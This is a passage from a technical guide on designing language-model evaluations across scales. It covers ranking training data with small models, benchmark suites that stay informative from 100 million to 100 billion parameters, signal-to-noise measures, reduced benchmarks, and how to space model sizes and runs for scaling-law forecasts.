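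Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate, DCLM gave a lower validation loss and higher benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. Both rates were typical choices, and the researchers ran three seeds for each. Tuning affects small models' scores (see the section on luck and tuning), and here it also changed which dataset did better.

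A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. After one training step with learning rate η, the validation loss falls by about

ηa − η²b/2

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss penalises a large step. Suppose that a is 1.0 and b is 8 for mixture X, while a is 0.9 and b is 4 for mixture Y.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with X | Fall in loss with Y |
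|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.0088 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Each mixture's best rate | 0.063 | 0.101 |

At a tiny rate only a matters, so X wins. At a higher rate the curvature term reverses the order.

Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. To test this they built 23 data recipes, meaning choices of sources, filters and rules for removing duplicates, and compared small models' rankings with those of larger models tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation with the larger model was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001 it rose above 0.92 for all three small models, which came from different families and had 70 to 125 million parameters. (The correlation is Spearman's, on which 1 means identical rankings.)

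These figures are closer to DataDecide's than they look. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 78% of pairs in the right order, and 0.92 to about 88%. The bigger practical gain may be at the top of the ranking, because decision accuracy counts every pair equally, while a developer mostly cares about not missing the best recipe. When the researchers kept only a few of the recipes ranked highest by small models trained at standard learning rates, the large model's validation loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe. The gap was consistently smaller when the small models used tiny rates.

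The one-step calculation doesn't explain why this works. In the last row of the table, Y is better once each mixture has its own best rate, so comparing the mixtures at a tiny rate would have led to the wrong choice. The researchers do prove that, in a simple type of network called a random feature model, mixtures rank in the same order at a small enough learning rate as they do in an infinitely wide network. For language models, the evidence is experimental and comes from more than 20,000 training runs.

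At a tiny learning rate, the ranking depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the validation text. The main ranking used validation text from the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, papers and code, and 10 of the 23 recipes were variations on the Pile. The tiny learning rate also improved rankings on most other domains and benchmarks. Still, a developer whose validation text poorly matches the model's intended use could get a very stable ranking that measures the wrong quality.

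### Why loss can compare architectures but not datasets

The second condition for carrying an order upwards was that both options share one curve from loss to score. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when this holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related a model's loss on general text to its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions:

answer loss = K × (text loss − E1)^κ + E2

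E1 and E2 are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved this curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it little, and changing the model size, learning rate or context length hardly moved it.

Their comparison of two architectures, Llama and Mamba, illustrates the difference. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba processes text through a running internal state. All the models below had about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a corpus of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader web corpus.

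| Training text | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

When trained on the same text, the two architectures have nearly equal text losses and similar answer losses. The C4 and Pile models also have nearly equal text losses, but the C4 models do better on HellaSwag and the Pile models do better on MMLU. The FineWeb-Edu models have by far the lowest text loss but do slightly worse than the C4 models on HellaSwag, so a developer who ranked these corpora by loss on FineWeb-Edu would choose the wrong one for that test.

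Patel and colleagues found a similar problem with 18 public reasoning models. The models' loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their scores on hard benchmarks. The models also differed in how they were trained after pretraining, so the corpus isn't the only possible cause of the low correlation.

This result helps compare architectures even when benchmark scores are at chance, because loss can still show a difference. If two designs train on the same text, the one that reaches a lower loss for the same compute should also do better on the tasks. But text loss predicts task performance only approximately. On ARC-Easy, the two FineWeb-Edu models had answer losses of 5.27 (Mamba) and 5.73 (Llama), despite their equal text loss. Models with equal answer losses can still differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities they assign to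 the wrong options. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one known exception, a method that trains a small model and then gradually adds layers, which changes how loss translates into accuracy.

Lourie and colleagues applied this approach to the position of normalization layers in a transformer. They first checked that accuracy on a few easy tests followed the same trend in loss for both designs, pre-norm and post-norm. They then fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm was more efficient over the range they tested. When each design had its own irreducible loss in the fit, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size, but when the two shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They couldn't tell from the data which fit was right. They chose pre-norm because it did better where the fits were most reliable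 and was easier to tune. The field had reached the same conclusion after several years. They don't recommend the same method for choosing data.

### Larger targets and other recipes

The result of a small experiment may have to carry over both to a larger model and to a different training recipe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a training choice as the expected result with the change minus the expected result without it, for one particular recipe. If a developer finds that data mixture X beats Y by 2 points at 1 billion parameters and relies on that result at 100 billion, they assume that the effect carries across scale. If they also change the learning rate or add more code to the data, they assume that it carries across recipes too.

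The two assumptions can fail independently. In the crossing example, X lost its lead because of scale alone. In Wang's DCLM comparison, changing the learning rate reversed the order at a single model size. König and colleagues report many successes across scale, especially for pretraining loss, and many failures across recipes. Controlled experiments on small models can show that a choice caused a difference at that size, but showing that either kind of transfer holds takes experiments on larger models.

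They also point out that, by definition, researchers can't use small models below a threshold to study behaviour that emerges above it. DataDecide's programming results suggest a partial way around this when the scoring hides progress, since ranking the corpora by answer probability worked even though ranking them by accuracy didn't. But if no measurement of the small models changes before the threshold, there is no basis for a ranking.

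So far the studies have had little chance to test this. The largest DataDecide models used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and Wang's targets also had at most 1 billion parameters. Many of the thresholds in Wei's survey lie above 10^22 FLOP. Two corpora could look the same in a 1-billion-parameter target even if one would bring a model past such a threshold much earlier than the other. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) offer some encouragement in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They found that the predictions of small and large models generally correlate highly across choices of training text, though they also note that a change of data doesn't affect both identically.

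To find out how far up in scale small-model rankings hold, researchers would have to train larger models on corpora from the bottom of the small-model ranking as well as the top. They would need to publish that ranking first, tune each large model to its own corpus, and include tests on which every small model scores at the floor. Ten corpora with three seeds each, at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP before tuning, or about 15% of the compute for the developer's planned 100-billion-parameter model. Ten corpora give 45 pairs, and a random ranking would get at least 80% of them right only about once in 100 tries, so even an experiment of this size could distinguish a useful ranking from a random one. Repeating it at a still larger size would show whether decision accuracy falls as the gap between small and large models grows, and whether it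 falls first on the tests that started at the floor.

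## Building a benchmark suite that is informative at several scales

A test can rank models or show a trend only if its scores reflect differences between them. The scores won't do so if all the models are too weak for the test or nearly perfect on it. Strong models score close to the maximum on ARC-Easy, a simpler companion to ARC-Challenge. Gu and colleagues report 63.4% for Pythia-1B and 97.7% for Llama 3 70B, and the second score leaves little room to recognise a better model. On MMLU the same two models scored 31.1% and 79.8%, which leaves more room above the stronger model but puts the weaker one close to chance.

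Scores on some tests rise from the floor to a high level over a narrow range of model sizes, as they did for GPT-3 on three-digit addition. If a developer tests models at sizes ten times apart, such a test may be informative at only one or two of those sizes. A suite therefore needs several tests of each skill that are informative over overlapping ranges of model size.

Dropping tests that small models fail saves money at first but leaves a suite that works only for small models. Suppose a developer starts with 20 tests and keeps the eight on which a 1-billion-parameter model beats chance. A model with 100 billion parameters may score above 95% on most of those eight, and the 12 discarded tests are most likely to show what it has gained. A better policy is to keep all 20 in the suite and note the model size at which each should become useful, even if nobody runs the hard ones on small models.

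### Answer formats for weak and strong models

Changing the answer format can make the same questions useful for weaker models. The OLMES experiments showed that weak models often need cloze scoring to beat chance, while strong models do better with lettered options. Cloze scores also stop improving earlier. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues tracked, they levelled off late in training while lettered scores kept rising. Cloze scoring can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", because it scores each option without showing the model the others.

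Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping each model's better score on each test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, follows the same rule. Size alone doesn't determine which format gives the higher score. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better with letters on five of the ten OLMES tests, while OLMo-7B, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B did better with cloze scoring on all ten.

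The better-score rule makes models easier to compare, but it can distort a trend across model sizes. On ARC-Challenge, the Llama 2 family's better score rises 13.1 points, from 54.2% at 7 billion parameters (cloze format) to 67.3% at 13 billion (lettered format). A public leaderboard that used cloze scoring for both models shows a gain of only 6.3 points, though its prompts also differed. About half of the 13.1-point gain may therefore come from switching formats.

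The rule also inflates the scores of models that perform at chance. If a model guesses independently in both formats on a 200-question test, the better of its two scores averages 1.7 points above chance. To fit a trend, a developer should record both scores at every model size and fit each format separately.

Gu and colleagues chose one method for each test to correct cloze scores for answer length, and used it for all 15 models. On average, this gave scores within about 1 point of those from the correction that suited each model best, so a developer can choose the correction in advance and avoid another source of artificial jumps.

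### Measuring signal against noise

Even when scores are above chance, they may not separate one model from another. *Signal and Noise* measures this with a ratio. The evaluator takes a group of models trained with similar compute, for example on different corpora, and calculates:

signal = (highest final score − lowest final score) / average final score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoint scores / their average

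The signal-to-noise ratio is the first number divided by the second. Here is a calculation for two tests, with invented scores for five models:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores of the five models | 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 | 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 |
| Last five checkpoints of one model | 33.6, 34.2, 34.0, 33.8, 34.4 | 24.5, 27.0, 25.5, 27.5, 25.5 |
| Signal | 0.235 | 0.154 |
| Noise | 0.009 | 0.047 |
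| Ratio | 25 | 3.3 |

On test B, one model's score moves by up to 2.5 points between checkpoints, and the best and worst of the five models differ by only 4 points, so their ranking could easily change if training stopped slightly earlier.

The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy (R² of 0.63 across tests), though neither signal nor noise did alone. The ratio also needs a baseline, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of models even when all the differences are due to chance. If equally good models have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation as the checkpoint noise, the ratio averages 2.3 for five models and 3.9 for 25.

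The researchers compared each test's usual score, such as accuracy, with answer loss per byte. The table gives the ratio for 25 models with 1 billion parameters each, and the decision accuracy of using 150-million-parameter models to rank the corpora for them.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, answer loss | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
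| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

With the usual scores, the two maths tests have ratios below the 3.9 expected from luck, and small models rank the corpora about as well as a coin toss. Answer loss makes both tests informative at this size. However, these decision accuracies use the same metric for the small and large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that small models usually identify the corpus with the lower answer loss at 1 billion parameters. The model trained on that corpus may not solve more problems. Answer loss can also make forecasts worse. On SQuAD, a reading test, it raised the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's result from 7.6% to 27.8%.

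The ratio can also help in choosing which parts of a test to use. A set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full set of 57 and improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance.

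A subject can also have a low ratio because every model tested is too weak for it. GSM8K's ratio of 1.2 is a reason not to rank 1-billion-parameter models by their GSM8K scores, but the benchmark may still be useful in a suite for larger models, so the developer has to measure the ratio again at each size.

### Selecting tasks for early training

Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024) describes a more detailed selection procedure. The company, which hosts open models and datasets, wanted tests that could compare training text in nine languages. It collected 185 tasks and trained 49 models, most with 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of text. The work took 73,000 hours of processor time on GPUs, the chips used to train and run models. The team judged each task on four properties:

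| Property | Measurement | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rank correlation between training step and score | At least 0.5 on average |
| Low noise | Average final score divided by the typical standard deviation between seeds | Above 20, except for written answers |
| Above chance | Best model's score minus the chance level | Above chance, with no stated margin |
| Stable ranking | Average Kendall's τ between consecutive checkpoints after 15 billion tokens | High, with no stated cutoff |

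The 96 tasks that remained make up a suite called FineTasks.

These criteria work only in combination, because a test on which every model is guessing can pass the noise requirement, and only the other criteria can remove it. The noise measure divides the average score, rather than the spread between models, by the standard deviation. If every model scores 25% on a four-option test, which is chance level, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the result is 25, which meets the requirement.

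The stable-ranking criterion covers a shorter period of training than developers care about. Hugging Face wanted rankings at 30 billion tokens to hold at 300 billion, and describes agreement between consecutive checkpoints as necessary for this but not sufficient. Two corpora can keep the same order at almost every pair of consecutive checkpoints and still swap places once, late in training. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a suite for Finnish, therefore goes too far in treating a value near 1 on the same measure as proof that a task predicts later results. The *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), a contest to design tests for early training, checks rankings over a longer period, from 200 billion to 1 trillion tokens. Neither check shows whether an order will hold for larger models.

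A task may also fail because of its wording or translation. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, met the criteria in six languages but not in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese versions before finding a reliable one, the only one written by native speakers rather than translated by machine.

Hugging Face left out tasks on which its models stayed at the floor, including many maths tasks. It called them useful but unsuitable for early training. That choice fits its purpose, but the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example would use about 4,400 times as much compute as one of these 1.5-billion-parameter runs. A developer could use Hugging Face's criteria to choose the easy part of a suite but shouldn't use them to decide which hard tasks to keep.

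### Easier versions and component tasks

When small models fail a hard task, a developer can add easier versions of it. For arithmetic, the tasks might progress from one-digit sums to longer numbers, then two-step calculations, and finally word problems. Small models' results on these tasks are useful if models learn the skills in roughly the same order.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones. A simple task might ask for the "-ing" form of a verb, and a combined one for the same form in capitals. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, during training and recorded when each model acquired each skill. How closely the models agreed on the order depended on how the researchers defined acquiring a skill:

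| A model has acquired a skill when it reaches | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| Half of its own best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 |

With relative thresholds, a model whose best score on a task is 4% counts as having acquired the skill at 2%, while a model whose best score is 90% doesn't count until it reaches 45%. These are very different levels of skill, which may explain the weaker agreement. A developer who wants to compare progress across sizes should therefore use a fixed score, such as 50%, for every model.

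The correlation of 0.86 supports graded tests, but it describes the order in which skills appear during training, and larger models may not add skills in the same order. Liu and colleagues also ranked all the skills a model never acquired as tied for last, so if two models fail the same difficult tasks, their orders will agree partly for that reason. Some tasks have only 10 or 20 questions, which makes the estimate of when a model passes 50% imprecise.

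In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either component. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. A model that fails a component test may therefore still pass the full task, perhaps because the component test has its own problems with format or wording.

Component scores alone are also a poor guide to when a model will be able to combine skills. Liu and colleagues estimated models' scores on combined tasks from their scores on other tasks with similar internal representations. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average error was 7 points when they included other combined tasks and 29 points when they used only simple ones. A suite therefore needs tasks that require two or three steps, as well as single-step tasks and full problems.

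Some tasks have no obvious easier version, and for these a developer can measure how well a small model predicts an expert's solution. Patel and colleagues' method needs only the text of the solution, which can come from a human expert or a closed commercial model. When they forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, the method's error was roughly half that of existing alternatives. No single measure was best for every task, but a weighted combination of measures ranked reasoning models on unseen tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a single measure chosen in the same way.

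### Partial credit on long tasks

Long tasks often have natural stages that an evaluator can score separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a chain of 32 attack steps. Before any model had finished the chain, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If AISI had recorded only full completions, that model would have scored zero, the same as one that failed at the first step.

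An average of 16 does not mean that the model was halfway to finishing. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p and that the first failure ends the attempt. The average number of completed steps is then

p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p)

If the success rate were the same at every step, it would have to be about 0.953 for a model to complete an average of 16 steps. Such a model would finish all 32 steps in about a fifth of its attempts, and the chance that it would never finish in ten attempts would be only about 9%. No model run completed all 32, which suggests that some later steps were harder than the early ones, unless AISI made few attempts. To predict when a model will finish, an evaluator needs the success rate at each step as well as the average.

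OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks by operating a computer, has both a full-completion score and a partial score. The two aren't comparable, as this invented example with ten tasks of ten stages each illustrates:

| Model | Stages completed | Full-completion score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | All ten on three tasks, none on the others | 30% | 30% |
| Q | Seven on every task | 0% | 70% |

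If one company publishes a full-completion score for model P and another publishes a partial score for model Q, Q appears far ahead, though it never finishes a task. Mixing the two kinds of score can also create a false trend within a model family if a developer uses partial scores for small models and full completion for large ones. The developer should record both scores at every size where the task is run and fit each separately.

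Partial scores also have a floor. If a task gives credit for leaving certain files unchanged, a program that does nothing will earn some points. Running such a program gives the score a weak model has to beat.

### Keeping the suite hard enough

The research organisation METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that the suite does not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

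Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model completes three of them, its true rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If it completes all five, the rate could still be as low as 55%. Repeating the same five tasks would give a more precise estimate of the model's success on them, but wouldn't show whether it could do other tasks of the same length.

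More tasks of this length would help, but each takes a skilled person at least two working days to complete once. Developers therefore have to prepare hard tasks before they need them. If they wait until a model passes nearly everything, they won't be able to tell how far its abilities exceed what the suite can measure.

### Running fewer questions and fewer benchmarks

A suite that covers every model size is expensive, so developers look for smaller sets of questions. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how well such sets preserve model rankings. For each set, they found the smallest accuracy gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the set still ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time.

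With ten questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. Ten MMLU questions chosen at random could reliably rank only models at least 20 points apart. The best method for sets this small, Anchor Points, groups questions on which existing models' confidence rises and falls together and keeps one question from each group.

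At about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the specialised methods, and every method, including random selection, could rank models about 2 points apart. Using 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, would cut the number of questions by 98%. If two models' errors were independent, ranking them with 250 questions would normally require a gap of nearly 4 points. A smaller gap is probably enough because models tend to get the same questions right, so much of the luck in choosing questions affects both equally. This helps less when models are guessing, so a developer may need more questions to compare models near the floor.

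Models of the same size are harder to compare because their scores are closer. Yauney and colleagues tested 32 models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro and found that 25 questions were too few to rank 51% of the pairs reliably. With 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs still could not be ranked reliably. Developers who compare training choices at a single size are likely to have similar difficulty.

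Another way to save money is to predict whole benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the combinations missing. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model two numbers (u1 and u2) and each benchmark two numbers (v1 and v2), and fits the known scores s with roughly

log(s/(1 − s)) = u1 × v1 + u2 × v2

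A few known scores are enough to estimate a new model's two numbers, and the formula then predicts its other scores. With results from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, half of the predictions were within 3.9 points of the published score. When the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release, the median error was 4.8 points. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison, but not for detecting small differences between training choices.

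Both kinds of reduction can miss a new threshold because they rely on results from existing models. Suppose every existing model guesses on 300 questions of a 1,000-question test, and the reduced test omits those questions because they don't distinguish the models. If a new model answers 75% of the 300 correctly instead of 25%, its score rises by 15 points on the full test but doesn't change on the reduced one. A random sample would include some of the 300 and could detect the change.

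Predicted scores have the same problem. While every model scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, no formula fitted to its scores could have predicted what kind of model would later do well on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves caution that a benchmark with predictable scores is still useful, because running it can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data. A developer can use predictions to skip routine tests, but should still run any test where earlier models scored at the floor.

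### A worked suite for four model sizes

Suppose the developer plans to test models with 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A suite for these models could have six components:

| Component | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | Start of the trend | Compares architectures | Checks the trend | Checks the forecast |
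| Easy science questions, cloze scoring | First scores above chance | Ranks training text | Detects faults in training | Detects faults in training |
| Broad knowledge questions | Answer loss | Cloze accuracy and answer loss | Cloze and lettered accuracy | Lettered accuracy, with cloze for continuity |
| Graded arithmetic | Copying numbers and one-digit sums | Two- and three-digit sums | Two-step calculations and word problems | Competition problems |
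| Long computer tasks | Prediction of expert solutions | Prediction of expert solutions | Stages completed, with solution prediction for continuity | Stages completed and full completion |
| Reserve of very hard tasks | Not run | Not run | Random sample, to confirm the floor | Full set, perhaps still near zero |

The assignments are first guesses based on other model families. In DataDecide, ranking by accuracy on ARC-Easy was informative even for very small models, so easy science questions are a reasonable choice at 100 million parameters. By the earlier loss formula, the 10-billion-parameter model's loss should be about 2.13. That is just below the 2.2 at which Du's models began to beat chance on lettered MMLU, so this developer's model may or may not have learned to answer by letter. The developer should check each assignment by comparing scores with chance and calculating the signal-to-noise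 ratio at that size.

Each component also needs at least one measurement that adjacent model sizes share. If the 1-billion-parameter model gets only cloze questions and the 10-billion-parameter model only lettered ones, the developer can't tell how much of any difference comes from scale. In graded arithmetic, each model should therefore also take the level below its own and the level above. This takes little extra compute because the questions are short.

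Testing at several levels of difficulty can help explain a low score. Suppose a 10-billion-parameter model gets 90% of single-step calculations right, 40% of two-step calculations and 2% of word problems. If the steps succeeded independently, it should get about 81% of the two-step calculations right. The 40% score suggests that the model has trouble combining steps, and the developer can look for improvement in the two-step score before the word-problem score rises.

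For the main tests, a fixed random sample of 1,000 questions would keep costs down while including some questions that no current model can answer. Tasks with scores near zero may need more attempts. The developer should write down the questions, formats and scoring rules before training the 100-billion-parameter model and keep every component, even if models score zero on it. If that model gets more than 90% on the hardest arithmetic level, the developer can add a harder level and run it on the 10-billion-parameter model too, so that the new level has results for more than one model size.

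## Choosing which model sizes and budgets to test

The developer now has a suite of tests and must decide which models to train and how much compute to spend. That depends on what the results are for. Models far smaller than the target may be enough to choose between two mixtures of training text, but they can't show that a large model lacks a dangerous ability.

| Decision | Largest model to test | Check |
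|---|---|---|
| Choosing between training recipes | Small models for a first round, then about a tenth of the target's parameters for the finalists | The same recipe wins at two or more sizes, and its lead isn't shrinking |
| Predicting a score | About a tenth of the target's parameters, with several sizes above the floor | A forecast for a held-out model, written down in advance |
| Ruling out an ability | The model in question, or a stronger one from the same family | Strong elicitation, and evidence that the test detects the ability in a model that has it |

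These distances are rules of thumb. If the training text grows in proportion to model size, training a model with a tenth of the target's parameters takes 1% of the target's compute. Most developers can do that a few times, but not for every recipe.

For ranking, developers can therefore use small models to remove the worst recipes, then larger models to choose among the rest. In the earlier crossing example, mixture X led at every size up to 1 billion parameters, but Y was better at 100 billion. At 10 billion, Y's task loss would already have been about 0.02 lower than X's. One run of each mixture at that size would probably have corrected the choice, provided that changing the seed moved the loss by much less than 0.02.

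The evidence is mixed on how far small models can be extrapolated to predict a larger model's actual loss or score. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with up to 34 million parameters, and it predicted loss well for a model eight times as large. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published training runs and reliably predicted the loss of a Pythia model 34 times as large as those in the fit. König and colleagues mention that the developers of a 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

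Other forecasts failed even though the small model was closer in size to the large one. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also tried to predict large models from a single smaller one, by borrowing part of the formula from another model family. For Meta's OPT family, the error in the predicted loss of the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% when predicting from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from one with 13 billion and 15% from one with 30 billion. Even 15% is a large error, because in the developer's family the whole predicted improvement from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters is only about 23% of the loss. These figures are all for loss, and forecasting a benchmark score adds the error of converting loss into a score.

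### Laying out the ladder

*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) points out that fitting a formula requires at least as many measurements as the formula has constants. A simple trend such as E + A/N^a, where N is model size, has three constants. Three sizes are just enough to fit the curve, with none left to test it, so four is the practical minimum. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls five models a safe bet.

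Model sizes that score at the floor shouldn't count towards this number when the developer wants to forecast a benchmark score. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* found that measurements show how fast error falls only after models have left the initial plateau. If four of five models score at chance, the developer has one useful point. The developer needs at least three sizes that score clearly above the floor to fit a curve with two constants and check it. With fewer, the developer needs an easier version of the test, a continuous metric or fine-tuned models before forecasting.

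Nobody has established the best spacing between sizes, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* leaves the question open. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many nearby ones. A straight line through points that are close together can tilt a long way without missing any of them by much. If each measurement has the same error and the trend is a straight line on logarithmic scales, three sizes spaced a factor of 10 apart give a slope ten times as precise as three spaced a factor of 1.26 apart.

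If model sizes are spaced very widely, a benchmark score can rise from its floor and level off between two of them, as the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla may have done. Roughly tripling the parameters at each step is a reasonable compromise. This puts two sizes in every tenfold range, and the compute per run grows about tenfold with each step.

Checkpoints saved during training add data with almost no extra compute. In the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, fits that used them predicted final loss much better than fits to the end of training alone, as long as the earliest checkpoints were left out. Dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error for some families, including OPT and Pythia, from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. The developer can't copy that cutoff, since the models with 100 and 300 million parameters train on only 2 and 6 billion tokens. Lourie and colleagues instead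 dropped the first two of eight checkpoints from each run, which works for models of any size.

Whether to train more sizes or repeat runs with different seeds depends on what is being measured. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends using compute for additional sizes rather than repeated runs of one size, because each new size is also trained with a new seed. It puts the variation in loss between seeds at up to about 4%, far above the roughly 0.1% in the pretraining runs described earlier. At either figure, extra sizes are a sensible way to improve a loss forecast. They help much less when benchmark scores fall into two clusters, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, because a jump between two sizes could come from size or from chance, and only repeated runs at the same size and settings can show which.

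One unusual model can distort a forecast based on only a few model sizes. In the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made some forecasts worse, even though it was larger than the other models in the fit. Cross-validation, which leaves out each model in turn and predicts it from the rest, did not identify the problem model in advance. The main protection is testing more sizes, so that each has less influence on the curve.

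The test on a held-out model should cover the same proportional increase in size as the real forecast. If the largest tested model has 10 billion parameters and the target has 100 billion, the developer can fit the trend on models with up to 1 billion and predict the 10-billion-parameter model's score, which is also a tenfold increase. Fitting on models with up to 3 billion makes it a weaker test, because the increase is only about threefold. Even if the prediction is correct, the forecast for the target may be wrong, because a threshold may lie above 10 billion parameters.

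### Dividing the runs between sizes

Small runs are so cheap that a developer can afford thorough tuning at the bottom of the ladder. When training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. According to Lourie and colleagues, a single run with 1 billion parameters then costs as much as:

| Parameters | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 134 million | 64 |
| 34 million | 1,024 |
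| 4 million | 65,536 |

Their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers used 639 runs at 4 million parameters, 640 at 34 million and 256 at 134 million. By this arithmetic, the 1,535 runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, and the 256 largest account for 86% of that.

The number of runs needed at each size also depends on γ, the number of settings that effectively matter at that size (see the section on luck and tuning). Lourie and colleagues calculate that if a model needs 100 random combinations of settings to get within a certain distance of its best loss when γ is 2, it needs about 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3. Since γ fell to about 1 in their larger models, using the same number of runs at every size would waste compute on the largest models or leave the smallest ones badly tuned.

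They combine this with a second quantity, leverage, which measures how much an error at one size moves the forecast. If u is the logarithm of model size, the leverage of size j on a forecast at size u* is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where K is the number of sizes, ū is the average of their logarithms, and S is the sum of the squared differences (u_k − ū)² over all K sizes. The formula comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of loss. It therefore applies to the part of the loss that can still shrink, and only if the developer knows the irreducible part.

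For a ladder of 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with or without a fifth model at 10 billion, the leverages are approximately:

| Parameters | Forecast for 10 billion, four sizes | Forecast for 100 billion, four sizes | Forecast for 100 billion, five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 300 million | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
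| 3 billion | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 billion | – | – | 1.0 |

If the 3-billion-parameter model's loss is 1% too high, the four-size forecast for a 100-billion-parameter model comes out 1.6% too high. If the smallest model's loss is too high, the fitted line is steeper and the forecast comes out too low. Errors at the middle sizes have little effect. With the fifth size added, a 1% error at any one size moves the forecast by at most 1.0%, down from 1.6%, which is the main statistical reason to include it.

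Lourie and colleagues then choose the number of runs at each size that minimises the total error in the forecast for a given budget. If γ is 1 at every size and tuning errors are otherwise similar, the best number of runs at size j is proportional to

(|h_j|/c_j)^(1/3)

where c_j is the cost of one run. With five sizes and costs that rise tenfold per step, this gives about 18, 6, 3, 2 and 1 runs, from smallest to largest. The largest size gets the fewest runs but about 82% of the compute.

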